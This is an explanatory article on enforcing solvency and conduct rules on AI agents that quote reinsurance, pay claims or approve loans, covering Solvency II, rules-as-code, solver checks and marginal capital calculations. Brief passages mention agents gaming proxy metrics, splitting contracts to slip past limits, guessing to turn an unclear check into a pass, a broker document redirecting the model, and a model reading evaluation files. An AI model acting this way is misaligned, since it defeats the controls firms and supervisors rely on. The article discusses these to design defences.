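# Building solvency and regulatory constraints into AI agents that make financial and insurance decisions

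## Capital rules, conduct rules and how an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Insurers, banks and investment firms use them mostly to prepare decisions, and in a few cases also let them make decisions, such as quoting a reinsurance treaty, paying a claim or placing an order. The rules for these decisions predate AI agents. Some are prudential constraints, meant to keep the firm able to meet its obligations, and others protect customers and markets. Building these rules into an agent means designing the software so that a decision must satisfy them before it takes effect.

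Reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy, is a good example because accepting one contract can commit a firm to tens of millions. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) proposes a group of cooperating agents for this work. Separate agents read the treaty wording, examine the exposures, model the hazard, set the price and evaluate the capital. Solvency rules limit what the group may do, and human experts keep the final authority. The mechanics are easier to see in a simpler and bolder arrangement, where a single agent does all of this and also binds the contract.

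Suppose a reinsurer has €600 million of capital that counts towards a requirement of €400 million (all figures in this example are invented). A broker sends in a windstorm treaty. The agent observes by reading the draft wording, the list of insured buildings and the loss history, and by querying the firm's systems for the current portfolio and capital position. It runs a catastrophe model through a software tool and proposes to take €20 million of the cover for a premium of €1.6 million. Software outside the language model then checks the proposal. It estimates that the treaty would raise the capital requirement by €12 million and compares the outcome with the firm's limits. If the proposal passes, the agent acts by sending the broker an acceptance. It then observes the updated portfolio, which has one more treaty and less room for the next. This repeated cycle is called the action loop.

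The check has to come before the acceptance goes out. Until then, the firm can easily undo any step, for example by discarding a bad price estimate. Once it has accepted a treaty, it usually cannot withdraw on the grounds that its software made a mistake.

### The rules the agent meets

The Solvency II Directive (2009/138/EC) sets the capital rules for insurers and reinsurers in the European Union. Under Articles 87 to 89, a firm's own funds, the capital it may count, consist mainly of the excess of its assets over its liabilities, plus subordinated debt. With the supervisor's approval, the firm may add certain commitments that it can call on when needed, such as letters of credit. The directive sorts own funds into three tiers by how well they absorb losses and restricts the use of the weaker tiers. The amount left after those restrictions is the firm's eligible own funds.

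A firm's eligible own funds must cover its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). Article 101 defines the SCR as the value-at-risk of basic own funds (own funds without the callable commitments) at 99.5% confidence over one year. This means the firm should hold enough to absorb any one-year loss except those so large that it expects them less than once in 200 years. Firms calculate the SCR with a standard formula that combines separate risks, or with an internal model that the supervisor has approved.

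The solvency ratio is eligible own funds divided by the SCR. The reinsurer in the example starts with a ratio of 600/400, or 150%. After the windstorm treaty, the ratio is 600/412, or about 146%, ignoring the small effect of the premium.

The Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR) is a second threshold, lower than the SCR. Article 129 calibrates it to a confidence level of 85% over one year and keeps it between 25% and 45% of the SCR, with an absolute floor in euros. The example firm's MCR is therefore between €100 million and €180 million. Only basic own funds count towards it.

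In the United States, state regulators compare an insurer's adjusted capital with a risk-based amount called the authorized control level. Below 200% of that level, the company must file a plan, and below 150% the regulator examines it and can order corrections. Below 100%, the regulator may take control of the company, and below 70% it must. Banks measure capital against risk-weighted assets. The international Basel III standards set minimums of 4.5% for common equity and 8% for total capital. They also add a 2.5% buffer, and a bank that uses any of it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

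Most firms stop well short of these legal thresholds because their boards set internal risk limits. If the example reinsurer wants to stay above a ratio of 145%, the windstorm treaty passes but a second treaty of the same size does not. The second treaty would take the ratio to 600/424, about 141%, although own funds would still exceed the SCR by €176 million. Whether an action is permissible thus depends on the state of the firm at that moment as much as on the action. Internal limits also catch errors that the legal requirement would allow. If the agent added a zero by mistake and proposed €200 million of cover, simple tenfold scaling would add €120 million to the SCR and leave a ratio of about 115%, which still meets the SCR but is far below the firm's own limit.

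Conduct rules govern how a firm treats its customers and behaves in markets. Many of them apply to an agent that settles household claims, and relatively few to a treaty between two professional firms. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies its existing rules to AI and has written no special regime. The most important of these rules for retail business is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for their customers. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA considers a firm responsible for those outcomes even when it delivers them through AI. In a joint statement of October 2026, summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), four British regulators likewise wrote that the autonomy of an agent acting for consumers does not reduce the responsibility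 of the organisation that deploys it. A duty to deliver good outcomes is harder to build into software than a capital limit, because there is no agreed formula for a good outcome.

### What a breach sets in motion

In law, the SCR works more as a trigger for supervisory intervention than as an absolute limit. An insurer that falls below it enters a supervised recovery with fixed deadlines, and a harsher procedure begins at the MCR.

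| Situation | What follows | Time allowed | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer sees a risk of missing the SCR within three months | It informs the supervisor | Immediately | 138 |
| Own funds no longer cover the SCR | It informs the supervisor, submits a recovery plan and restores cover or reduces its risk | Immediately for the notice, two months for the plan, six months for the recovery | 138 |
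| Own funds no longer cover the MCR | It informs the supervisor, submits a short-term finance scheme and restores cover or reduces its risk | Immediately for the notice, one month for the scheme, three months for the recovery | 139 |
| The finance scheme is manifestly inadequate, or the insurer fails to carry it out | The supervisor withdraws the authorisation | Three months to comply with an approved scheme | 144 |

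The periods start on the day the insurer observes the breach. A supervisor may extend the six months by another three, or by up to seven years if the European insurance authority has declared an exceptional adverse situation. The supervisor may also restrict what the insurer does with its assets, in exceptional circumstances after an SCR breach and more readily after an MCR breach.

An insurer with a solvency ratio of 95% is still in business and still owes its policyholders their claims. Article 138 does not automatically ban new contracts, though a recovery plan may well restrict them. A program that refused every action while the ratio was below 100% would block valid claims and the purchase of reinsurance, which is one of the quickest ways to lower the SCR. A usable rule has to compare the insurer's position before and after the action and treat an improvement differently from a deterioration.

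The check has a second limitation. An insurer can fall below its SCR even when its agents do nothing, because a drop in the value of its investments reduces own funds. The check therefore cannot guarantee solvency by itself. If the calculation is right, it can guarantee only that no checked decision caused the shortfall.

Other rules prohibit specific actions. Sanctions law forbids paying a listed person without a licence from the authorities, even if the firm's solvency ratio is 300%. EU law prohibits trading on inside information. Since December 2012, following a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, insurers in the EU may not charge men and women different premiums because of their sex. None of these rules has a recovery period, and an agent can break one with a single action. They therefore call for hard constraints in software, which block the action. A falling solvency ratio leaves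 more room for soft constraints, which raise a warning or penalise the action, before a hard limit applies.

The capital rules will change from 30 January 2027, when member states must apply Directive (EU) 2025/2, which amends Solvency II. The SCR and MCR remain separate thresholds. The amendments give supervisors new powers over liquidity, and over dividends during exceptional sector-wide shocks. They also lower the cost-of-capital rate in the risk margin, a component of an insurer's liabilities, from 6% to 4.75%. Lower liabilities mean higher own funds, so the same portfolio can have a different solvency ratio before and after that date. Directive (EU) 2025/1, a companion law that applies from the same day, requires part of the market to prepare recovery plans in advance. An agent's rules therefore need effective dates, and someone has to check them against the national laws that implement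 the directives. British insurers follow a separate version of Solvency II that the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority maintains.

### How far firms use agents

The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA, published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which included the questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of these 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

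The same share of firms, 80%, reported agents that support human decisions. Another 46% figure covers firms with agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. These shares overlap because a firm could report several kinds. The most common types were office productivity and coding agents. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Judging by these figures, agents that bind treaties on their own are still rare in Britain.

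Participation in the survey was voluntary (Whittaker, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), and firms with AI work to show may have been more willing to answer. Legal 500 adds that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, which weakens comparisons over time, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Percentages of firms also count a small broker with one coding assistant the same as a large bank, although the ten largest users among the respondents account for 43% of all reported AI systems (Lewis Silkin, 2026, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*).

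*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, gives a wider but rougher picture. It surveyed 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions, among them 203 fintechs, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Of the industry respondents, 52% were using agentic AI in some form, with 29% only piloting it and 23% further along. Use was higher among fintechs (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). Fintechs make up well over half of the industry sample, so the 45% is the better guide to banks and insurers. The centre also circulated the questionnaire through partner organisations and individual contacts, so this sample is not random either. I would not read the gap between its 52% and the British 80% as a difference between countries, because the two surveys asked different populations different questions.

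### Four places for a rule

A firm that wants its reinsurance agent to respect the 145% limit can put that limit in a policy document, in the model's instructions or training, in a check before execution, or in a review afterwards. Many firms will use all four, but each serves a different purpose.

A policy document sets the limit and establishes who is responsible for it. Without one, nobody knows what the software should enforce. But a policy takes effect only through the people who read it, and none of them is involved when an agent sends an acceptance at night. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full respondents to the British survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. The FCA also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before they had clear governance arrangements. According to National Law Review, those firms had no clear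 route for escalating risks when they emerged.

Putting the limit in the model's instructions lets the agent account for it when deciding what to propose. This saves time because the agent makes fewer proposals that have no chance of approval. Instructions can also cover things that are hard to reduce to a calculation, such as how to write to a bereaved customer. They make a breach less likely but don't rule it out, because a language model can misread an instruction or lose track of it in a long task, and text in a broker's document may lead it to do something else. The model also lacks the firm's current solvency ratio unless a tool supplies it.

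Another difficulty with training is that the firm often does not control it. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, against 24% for systems from third parties. Members of an advisory group convened by the Bank of England said that vendors change their models, often at short notice, and that the firms using them have limited control over this (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). After such a change, a firm may need to test again whether the model stays within its limits.

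A check before execution can stop the acceptance. It compares the proposed action with the limit and blocks any action that would breach it, regardless of the model's reasoning. This works only if the agent has no other route to the broker and software can evaluate the rule. International regulators have started to favour such controls. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across countries, proposed non-binding practices in 2026 that include boundaries on what agents can do and human approval for transactions above certain thresholds, as Reuters (2026) reported. Some members of the Bank of England's group also thought predefined circuit breakers were appropriate for certain higher-risk uses.

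The check is reliable only if its inputs are correct. If the agent misreads the windstorm treaty and enters a cap on losses that the wording does not contain, the software will correctly calculate a small increase in the SCR from that false input, and the treaty will pass the check.

Dong raises a more basic objection, that fixed deterministic workflows cannot in general enforce rules that depend on history, and gives changing SCR constraints as an example. The proof concerns a workflow that keeps no record of earlier events. Such a workflow sees only today's submission, so it cannot tell whether a treaty is permissible when that depends on what the firm wrote last month. But a program can get the history it needs by reading last month's treaties from the firm's books. The proof does not show that a language model must do the checking. Dong also argues that nobody can write every regulatory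 contingency into one static program, which seems right for conduct rules but much less so for a limit on a ratio.

A review afterwards cannot prevent the decision it examines. This is a serious defect for the treaty, because the reinsurer is already on risk, but it hardly matters for a draft letter or an internal estimate. Of the four controls, only reviews can detect problems nobody foresaw, such as a run of treaties that each passed the check but all depend on the same misreading. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from regulated firms, at roundtables in late 2025, suggested putting more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes, because agents make it harder to keep a person in every decision. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI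 failures and near-misses. A proposal that the check blocked at the last moment could be such a near-miss, and the firm will learn of it only if somebody looks at what the check refused.

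## Turning a rule into a test that software can run

A pre-execution check can apply a rule only after someone has rewritten the rule as a condition on data the firm holds. How fully a rule can be rewritten this way depends on the kind of rule.

A board's requirement that the solvency ratio stay at or above 130% is a numerical limit. Checking it takes one line of code, but the hard part is calculating what the ratio would be after the proposed action. A ban on insuring sanctioned parties is a list rule. Software can look up a name quickly, but it also has to handle spelling variants, innocent people who share a listed name, and companies that a listed person owns.

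A requirement that the underwriting committee approve any contract above €10 million is a procedure, so the test checks for a record of the approval and confirms that the approval covers this contract at this size. The test also has to add up related contracts, because otherwise an agent could accept €12 million of risk as two contracts of €6 million and skip the committee.

The duty to give customers fair value is an open-ended standard, and no field in the firm's systems records whether it has been met. *interwhen* (2026), which presents a system that generates checking programs from policy text, likewise separates deterministic rules from informal guidelines such as "prioritize customer satisfaction". Formal models of insurers can hide this difference. Kurz (2025), in *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers*, describes an insurer as maximising expected utility under constraints.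 The capital constraint is an inequality, E[L(a)] ≤ C, where L(a) is the liabilities that follow from decision a and C is the available capital. The legal constraint is a ∈ D_legal, meaning that the decision belongs to the set of lawful decisions. The notation is correct, but a programmer cannot implement the legal constraint until someone works out how to tell whether a decision is in the set.

### From the statute to the running test

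Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, applied most of this process to an insurance capital rule. Taiwan's Insurance Act sorts insurers into four levels of capital adequacy and attaches measures to the lower three. A language model wrote the rule as formulas, and an SMT solver tested them. An SMT solver looks for values that make a set of logical and arithmetic formulas all true, and reports if there are none.

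Someone first has to find all the text that belongs to the rule, in this case two articles of the act and four of its enforcement rules, and settle what the words mean. For example, the rule depends on whether an insurer has executed its improvement plan. Lawyers could disagree about whether an insurer that has raised half of the promised capital has done so, but the formula accepts only yes or no, so whoever enters the answer decides the legal question, perhaps without noticing.

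The formal condition uses the ratio r, own capital divided by risk capital, times 100. An insurer is at level 1 if r is 200 or more, at level 2 from 150 up to 200, and at level 3 from 50 up to 150. It is at level 4 if r is below 50 or its net worth is negative. The insurer faces a penalty if it has not carried out the measures for its level. At level 2 it must submit and execute a plan. Level 3 also requires a person's removal from office and an approval concerning assets.

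Each quantity then becomes a data field with a type, a unit and a source. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product that translates company policies into logic, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the written descriptions of the fields the most important factor in translation accuracy. Units need the same care, because if own capital were entered in thousands and risk capital in millions, the ratio would be a thousand times too high and the software would place an insurer in serious trouble at level 1. When a language model extracts fields from a contract, as Dong's treaty agent does, any misreading also ends up in the data.

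Test cases should sit where a plausible mistake would change the answer. These would suit the Taiwanese rule:

| Ratio r | Net worth | Right answer | Mistake the case exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Positive | Level 1 | Writing "above 200" for "200 or more" |
| 149.9 | Positive | Level 3 | Rounding the ratio before the comparison |
| 250 | Negative | Level 4 | Leaving out the net-worth condition |
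| Missing | Positive | Cannot tell | Treating an empty field as zero |
| Missing | Negative | Level 4 | Giving up at the first empty field |

Passing easy test cases is weak evidence that a program applies a rule correctly. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports four attempts to have a language model turn written rules into code. Three of the four programs ran and passed as correct but were wrong. In a rule about satellites, the error involved a distance function that ignores altitude, so it gave a distance of zero metres between two points 400 kilometres apart in height. The model dated from January 2024 and newer ones translate rules better, but the error to look for is still a program that runs smoothly and computes the wrong thing.

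Next, a lawyer signs off on the test, which adds little if the lawyer can't read the code. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied a similar problem with the policies that control access to cloud systems. Their tool describes in plain language which requests a policy allows. People reviewing policy changes with it improved their accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%. Cloud permissions are simpler than statutes, but the result suggests giving the lawyer a plain-language description of what the test permits, and the table of cases, alongside the code.

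The approved rule needs a version number and an effective date. AWS has its customers save an unchangeable version of the tested rules before they deploy it. The firm must also keep old versions, since a claim for last year's storm may fall under last year's rules. The newest document is not always the right one. In US income tax, the authorities publish each year's amounts the previous autumn, so in December the newest document covers the following year. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) found that using amounts from one year off changed the tax by at least 1% on half of a set of synthetic returns.

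### When the test cannot tell

The Taiwanese insurer had own capital of 111.09 against risk capital of 100, which put it at level 3. It had submitted an improvement plan but had not executed it. Hsia and colleagues gave the solver these facts, the formulas and the assumption that no penalty applied. The solver found no values that satisfied all of them, so the insurer was in breach. They then asked for the smallest change that would make the insurer compliant, and the solver returned one change, which was to execute the plan.

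Under the formulas as written, that answer is too lenient. Level 3 also requires the removal and the approval, and neither is among the facts that the system extracted from the case. The system leaves unmentioned facts open, so the solver could treat both requirements as met. This is harmless in a search for possible remedies, but in a check before a binding decision it would let missing information count as compliance.

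A test with only two results has to treat missing information as either a pass or a fail. A better design uses the solver to check whether, given the known facts, the action could break the rule and whether it could satisfy it. The action passes if it can only satisfy the rule and fails if it can only break it. If both are possible, the facts do not settle the matter and the result is "cannot tell". If neither is possible, the facts or the rules contradict each other. The result is also "cannot tell", but the problem needs a different repair.

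AWS's product works similarly. Besides valid and invalid, it has a result for answers that could be true or false depending on assumptions, and AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* describes another for contradictions. If confidence in the translation from ordinary language falls below a threshold, the product reports an ambiguity and gives no verdict, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*.

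When a test returns "cannot tell", the software should hold the action, because the firm can delay an acceptance but usually cannot recall one. The next step depends on why the result is unclear. If a sanctions check is missing a date of birth, the software can fetch it from the customer record and run the test again. The agent must not guess, because it could then turn any "cannot tell" into a pass. A disputed reading of the law goes to a person with the authority to settle it. A contradiction in the rules goes to whoever maintains them, since it may affect every later decision.

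Holding an action back can also do harm. A reinsurer that answers a broker a day late may lose a treaty, but a delayed claim can leave a policyholder whose house has burnt down without money they need. The third result therefore needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it, at least for claims. It should stay separate from a fail, even though combining the two would be simpler, because otherwise everyone who shares a name with a listed person would fail the sanctions check.

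### Three ways to write the rule

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) traces its own work back to 1986, when researchers encoded the British Nationality Act in the logic language Prolog. Writing laws as programs is now called rules as code. Programmers and lawyers write the rules by hand, often in a language made for the purpose, such as Catala. Bae reports that a Catala version of the family-benefit rules matched the official simulator and revealed a rule that another system, OpenFisca, had left out. Hand-written code still depends on how its writers interpret the law. In an Australian study that Bae also cites, legally trained people who encoded the Copyright Act produced different results unless they had first agreed on the key terms.

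Policy languages are narrower. In Cedar, for example, an author writes short statements about who may do what to which resource and under what conditions. The €10 million rule fits this form well, as a statement forbidding the agent to accept a contract above that size unless the record shows committee approval. A solvency ratio fits less well, and it is easier to have another program calculate it and pass it in as a field. Policies in such a narrow language are easier to check automatically. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a language model to draft Cedar policies from an agent's written instructions. A parser then rejects drafts with contradictions or with conditions that have no effect, and its findings are certain. A second language model compares the remaining drafts with the original wording, but its judgments about meaning are estimates.

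In the most ambitious approach, a language model translates legal text into general logic, and a solver or a theorem prover does the checking. A theorem prover such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof. A simple rule looks much the same in a solver as in a theorem prover. AWS gives the example `(=> (> loanAmount 500000) requiresCosigner)`, which means a loan above 500,000 needs a co-signer.

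A rule can be translated into a test once, long before any decision, and people can inspect the translation. Asking a model to apply the rule afresh each time gives up that advantage. Simpson, Kozak and Doake tested this approach on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". On a synthetic construction-insurance wording, GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% in March 2026 and 100% in April, with the same prompt, the same model name and no announced change. Although the score improved, a firm that relied on its March tests would have been using a system it had not tested.

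Software also has to check the agent's decisions against the formulas. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a financial agent for which software generates formal rules and places them in the model's prompt as guidance. Used this way, even precise formulas have the same weaknesses as any other instruction.

### How often the translation is right

Hsia and colleagues made the measurement closest to insurance and banking. They had a language model encode the law and the facts of 87 cases in which Taiwan's financial regulator had imposed a penalty. Reviewers accepted the first version in 75 cases (86.2%). Typical errors included omitted customers and formulas that contradicted each other.

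Every case was a known violation, and when the solver found no breach, the system revised the formulas until the solver found one. The experiment could therefore detect formulas that missed a real violation, but not formulas that would also flag compliant firms. The paper's 100% score for finding ways back to compliance is even less informative, because the solver's own results served as the correct answers and a perfect score was almost guaranteed.

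The fact that code runs is weak evidence that it is accurate. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), language models turned legal reasoning problems into solver code and had a chance to repair code that failed. All of Claude's code was usable after any repairs, but 25.5% of its classifications were wrong. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), GPT-4o turned 13 US state data breach laws into Python structures. The paper reports near-perfect compilation and strong but less uniform results for the content.

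Another way to measure the problem is to compare translations with each other. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law and used a solver to find every combination of facts on which two versions gave different answers. About half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare differed on at least one combination. Even versions with closely matching structure could differ on many cases. The models were given only the article itself, without the guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult, so a well-prepared translation should do better.

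Some of these disagreements point to real uncertainty in the law. The EU's AI Act bans systems that categorise people by race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models read the exception as covering any police use, and four also required the data to be lawfully acquired. Commentators disagree about the same sentence. An insurer could have its own rules translated independently two or more times and send the cases where the translations differ to its lawyers. Agreement between translations is less informative, because Vernie and Grabmair also found two models making the same mistake about unfair contract terms, which comparing those two would never have exposed.

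Bae's results show how much measured accuracy depends on the answer key. The task was to decide whether Korean listed companies counted as small or medium enterprises (SMEs) in a given year, and the test data covered 10,901 company-years. Given exactly the right provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that matched Bae's hand-written rule in 98.9% of cases and the companies' disclosed status in 89.0%. Anyone who graded the programs only against their own reading of the law would have reported just the 98.9%. The 89.0% is not a pure measure of legal accuracy, though, because companies make mistakes too.

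Bae discarded an early round because names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of its 78 logs. In that round, a model working without the legal text gave the correct revenue ceiling every time, compared with 60% of the time when it was isolated from the files. A firm that uses a model to write its rules should keep the test answers where the model cannot read them.

Vendors publish higher numbers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. That figure is a best case, and it measures how accurately the system judges a model's answers, not the share of legal rules it encodes faithfully. Simpson and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such a system, report a perfect score on their 225 scenarios but acknowledge that this follows from running the rules they wrote. Their better evidence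 is that their engine beat each of three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks.

### A valid proof of the wrong rule

A solver or prover can establish that an action satisfies a formula, given certain facts, but not that the formula means the same as the law, because the law is not part of its input. More computing power does not help with this. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses Lean to check agents' tool calls, notes in its review of related work that an incorrect translation can lead to the same solver verdicts as a correct one. A wrong formula can therefore pass a set of test cases.

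The Korean rules provide a good example. Suppose a bank reserves a cheaper loan for SMEs and lets an agent approve it. A manufacturer applies in March 2017. Its average revenue is 120 billion won, the ceiling for its industry is 100 billion, and its assets are 200 billion (the company and its figures are invented). Leaving aside some further conditions, the main text of the law gives this test:

SME = (revenue ≤ ceiling) and (assets < 500 billion)

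The revenue is above the ceiling, so the solver correctly proves that the company fails the test, and the bank refuses the loan. But the company was an SME under the rules before 2015. When the government introduced the new ceilings, it added a transitional provision that let such companies keep their status until 31 March 2018. The provision is in the addenda at the end of the decree, and the main text does not mention it. The right test is:

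SME = [(revenue ≤ ceiling) and (assets < 500 billion)] or [(SME before 2015) and (date ≤ 31 March 2018)]

The manufacturer passes this one. The two formulas give the same result for every company that meets both the revenue and the asset limit, every company that was not an SME before 2015, and every date after March 2018, so a tester could try hundreds of cases without finding the error. In Bae's data, a rule without the provision matched companies' disclosures in 83% to 86% of cases for 2015 to 2017. Adding the provision raised the match to between 89% and 90%.

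Bae found the gap by comparing the rule with someone else's records, and a firm can do the same with its own past decisions, looking for cases where they disagree with the rule. In a sample of 60 remaining disagreements in the Korean data, about a third pointed to requirements on company ownership that Bae's rule had left out. The records also need checking, because about 2% of the labels in an early version of the dataset were wrong, and correcting them changed one of the findings.

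That finding concerned the period after March 2018, when it is unclear whether the protected companies could claim a further three years of grace. The disclosures support the stricter reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the question matters, but no court or ministry has decided it. The test should return "cannot tell" for these companies until the bank's lawyers choose a reading and sign it.

### Open standards: people or proxies

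Fair value is harder to turn into a test, because better drafting will not produce a formula for it. One option is to leave such standards to people. Even AWS, which sells automated reasoning to financial firms, describes the method as unsuitable for subjective decisions that need human judgement. German hospital regulation also uses such a standard. Hospitals that perform fewer than a minimum number of operations can still be entitled to perform them, depending on whether the insurers have "justified substantial doubts". In Bae's data, the share of sites below the threshold that were entitled rose from 34% to 64% as the rules for applying that standard changed, which a fixed threshold could not have reflected.

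The alternative is a computable proxy, a number that stands in for the standard. For fair value, the obvious candidate is the share of premiums that a product pays out in claims. Software can apply this test in the same way to every customer, across thousands of decisions a day. Human reviewers can't handle that many, and they are inconsistent, especially when they are tired or in a hurry. But the payout share can be misleadingly low or high. Good cover against a rare flood may pay nothing for ten years, and a product with a high payout share may still be useless to a particular customer. An agent rewarded for sales will also tend to exploit whatever the proxy doesn't measure.

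Much of this conflict goes away if the proxy can stop a decision or send it to a person but can never approve one. A very low payout share is a good reason to review a product, but a high one does not prove that the product is fair. The firm can also make the judgement earlier, when people have time for it. A committee can assess a product's value once a year, name the customers it suits and record the result. Before each sale, software then checks that the product is on the approved list, the assessment is still current and the customer belongs to the intended group. These checks combine a list rule and a procedure, both of which can run in milliseconds.

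This works less well for claims, where what is fair often varies from case to case. For example, whether an insurer should excuse a widow who reported a loss three weeks late depends on her circumstances. Software can confirm that the report was late and, if the file records it, that she was recently bereaved. It can then pass the claim to someone who can decide.

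## Calculating what one decision does to solvency

Unlike fair value, the solvency ratio has an agreed formula. But the result depends on everything else the firm has insured and invested in, so an agent cannot tell from a draft treaty alone whether signing it would breach the limit.

### The same treaty in two portfolios

The standard formula of Solvency II starts with a separate capital requirement for each broad kind of risk, known as a module. The main modules are market, counterparty default, life, health and non-life risk. The formula then combines them:

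SCR = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ Corrᵢⱼ × SCRᵢ × SCRⱼ )

The sum covers every combination of two modules, including each module with itself. Corrᵢⱼ is the assumed correlation between two modules, which measures how far their risks go wrong together. Annex IV of the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) sets it at 0.25 for market and non-life risk, 0.5 for counterparty default and non-life risk, and 0 for life and non-life risk. If every correlation were 1, the total would equal the modules' requirements added together. Lower correlations reduce the total, reflecting the fact that the worst year for shares is unlikely to be the worst year for storms as well.

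The complete SCR also includes a charge for operational risk and some adjustments, which the examples below leave out. Another charge, for intangible assets, is easy to misplace when transcribing the formula. The typed-out formula in the online rulebook of EIOPA, the European insurance authority, has it inside the square root. It belongs outside, because it is in euros and everything else under the root is in euros squared.

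Take an insurer with own funds of 150, non-life risk of 80 and market risk of 60 (invented figures, in millions of euros). Its SCR is:

√(80² + 60² + 2 × 0.25 × 80 × 60) = √12,400 = 111.4

The two modules add up to 140, so diversification saves the firm almost 29. Its solvency ratio is 150/111.4, or 134.7%.

The marginal SCR of an action is the SCR with the action minus the SCR without it. If a treaty adds 4 to non-life risk, the SCR rises from 111.4 to 114.8, so the treaty's marginal SCR is 3.4. For an insurer with non-life risk of 20 and market risk of 100, the same treaty raises the SCR from 106.8 to 108.5, so its marginal SCR is only 1.7. The second insurer needs half as much extra capital because most of its risk is market risk.

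Even the 4 depends on the rest of the portfolio. The non-life module combines a requirement for premiums and reserves with one for catastrophes, using the same kind of formula. A windstorm treaty therefore adds more to the module's total for a firm that already insures thousands of houses on that coast than for one that insures none there.

A program can estimate the new ratio conservatively without calculating a square root. As long as the correlations stay fixed, an increase in one module can never raise the SCR by more than the same amount. The program can therefore add the treaty's 4 to the SCR of 111.4 and get a ratio of just over 130%. However, this method rejects some business the firm could take. If the limit is 130%, a treaty that adds 4.5 to non-life risk fails this test, at 129.5%, although the real ratio would be 130.2%.

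Buying reinsurance lowers the SCR, but a check that looks at only one module overstates the reduction. Suppose the first insurer buys cover that cuts its non-life risk from 80 to 70. On its own, this lowers the SCR by 8.4. But the reinsurer might fail to pay, so the purchase also creates counterparty default risk. If that risk is 5, the SCR falls by only 5.9.

The correlations can change as well. In the market module, EIOPA sets the correlation parameter at 0 when rising interest rates determine the interest-rate requirement and at 0.5 otherwise. For example, an insurer with 20 of interest-rate risk and 40 of spread risk (the risk that bonds lose value because investors demand more compensation for default) needs 44.7 for the two together if rising rates are the worse scenario and 52.9 if falling rates are. A small sale of long-dated bonds by an agent can make falling rates the worse scenario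 and so raise the requirement by 8.2. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) lowers the correlation between spread risk and falling rates from 0.5 to 0.25, which reduces the 52.9 to 49.0. A program that estimates marginal SCR by extrapolating linearly from the last few trades would miss both changes.

In the reinsurance system that Dong proposes, a capital agent calculates the marginal SCR of each treaty and objects if the result breaks a limit. Dong tested the system on 500 synthetic treaties with an approximation of the standard formula. One case was a property treaty covering $100 million of losses above the first $50 million. A conventional rule-based program priced it with fixed loadings that ignored the rest of the portfolio, and only later checks revealed the resulting SCR breach. The agents found the problem before quoting and revised the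 price. This is good evidence for calculating marginal SCR before a decision, but poor evidence that language models must do it, because Dong's rule-based program never made the calculation. Dong also writes that the agents made fewer proposals that violated solvency rules, but the main results table has no column for violations.

### Two treaties and one floor

Suppose the first insurer's board has set an internal floor of 130%. With own funds of 150, the SCR may not exceed 115.4. Two brokers each send a treaty that would add 4 to non-life risk.

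| Position | Non-life risk | SCR | Solvency ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either treaty | 80 | 111.4 | 134.7% | |
| With one treaty | 84 | 114.8 | 130.7% | Pass |
| With both treaties | 88 | 118.3 | 126.8% | Fail |

If one agent handles the treaties in turn and the firm updates its figures in between, the agent accepts the first and refuses the second. If two agents work at the same time, both read this morning's figures, when non-life risk was 80. Each calculates a ratio of 130.7% and accepts, and the firm ends the day at 126.8%. Each agent's arithmetic is correct, but its check leaves out the decision the other agent is making, so a better language model would not help.

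Splitting a contract can get around this floor, as it can a committee's size threshold. A treaty that adds 8 fails the check, but two halves that add 4 each will pass if the agent checks both against the morning's figures. This can happen without the agent intending to evade the limit, since reinsurers often take shares of several layers of the same programme and may process each layer as a separate contract.

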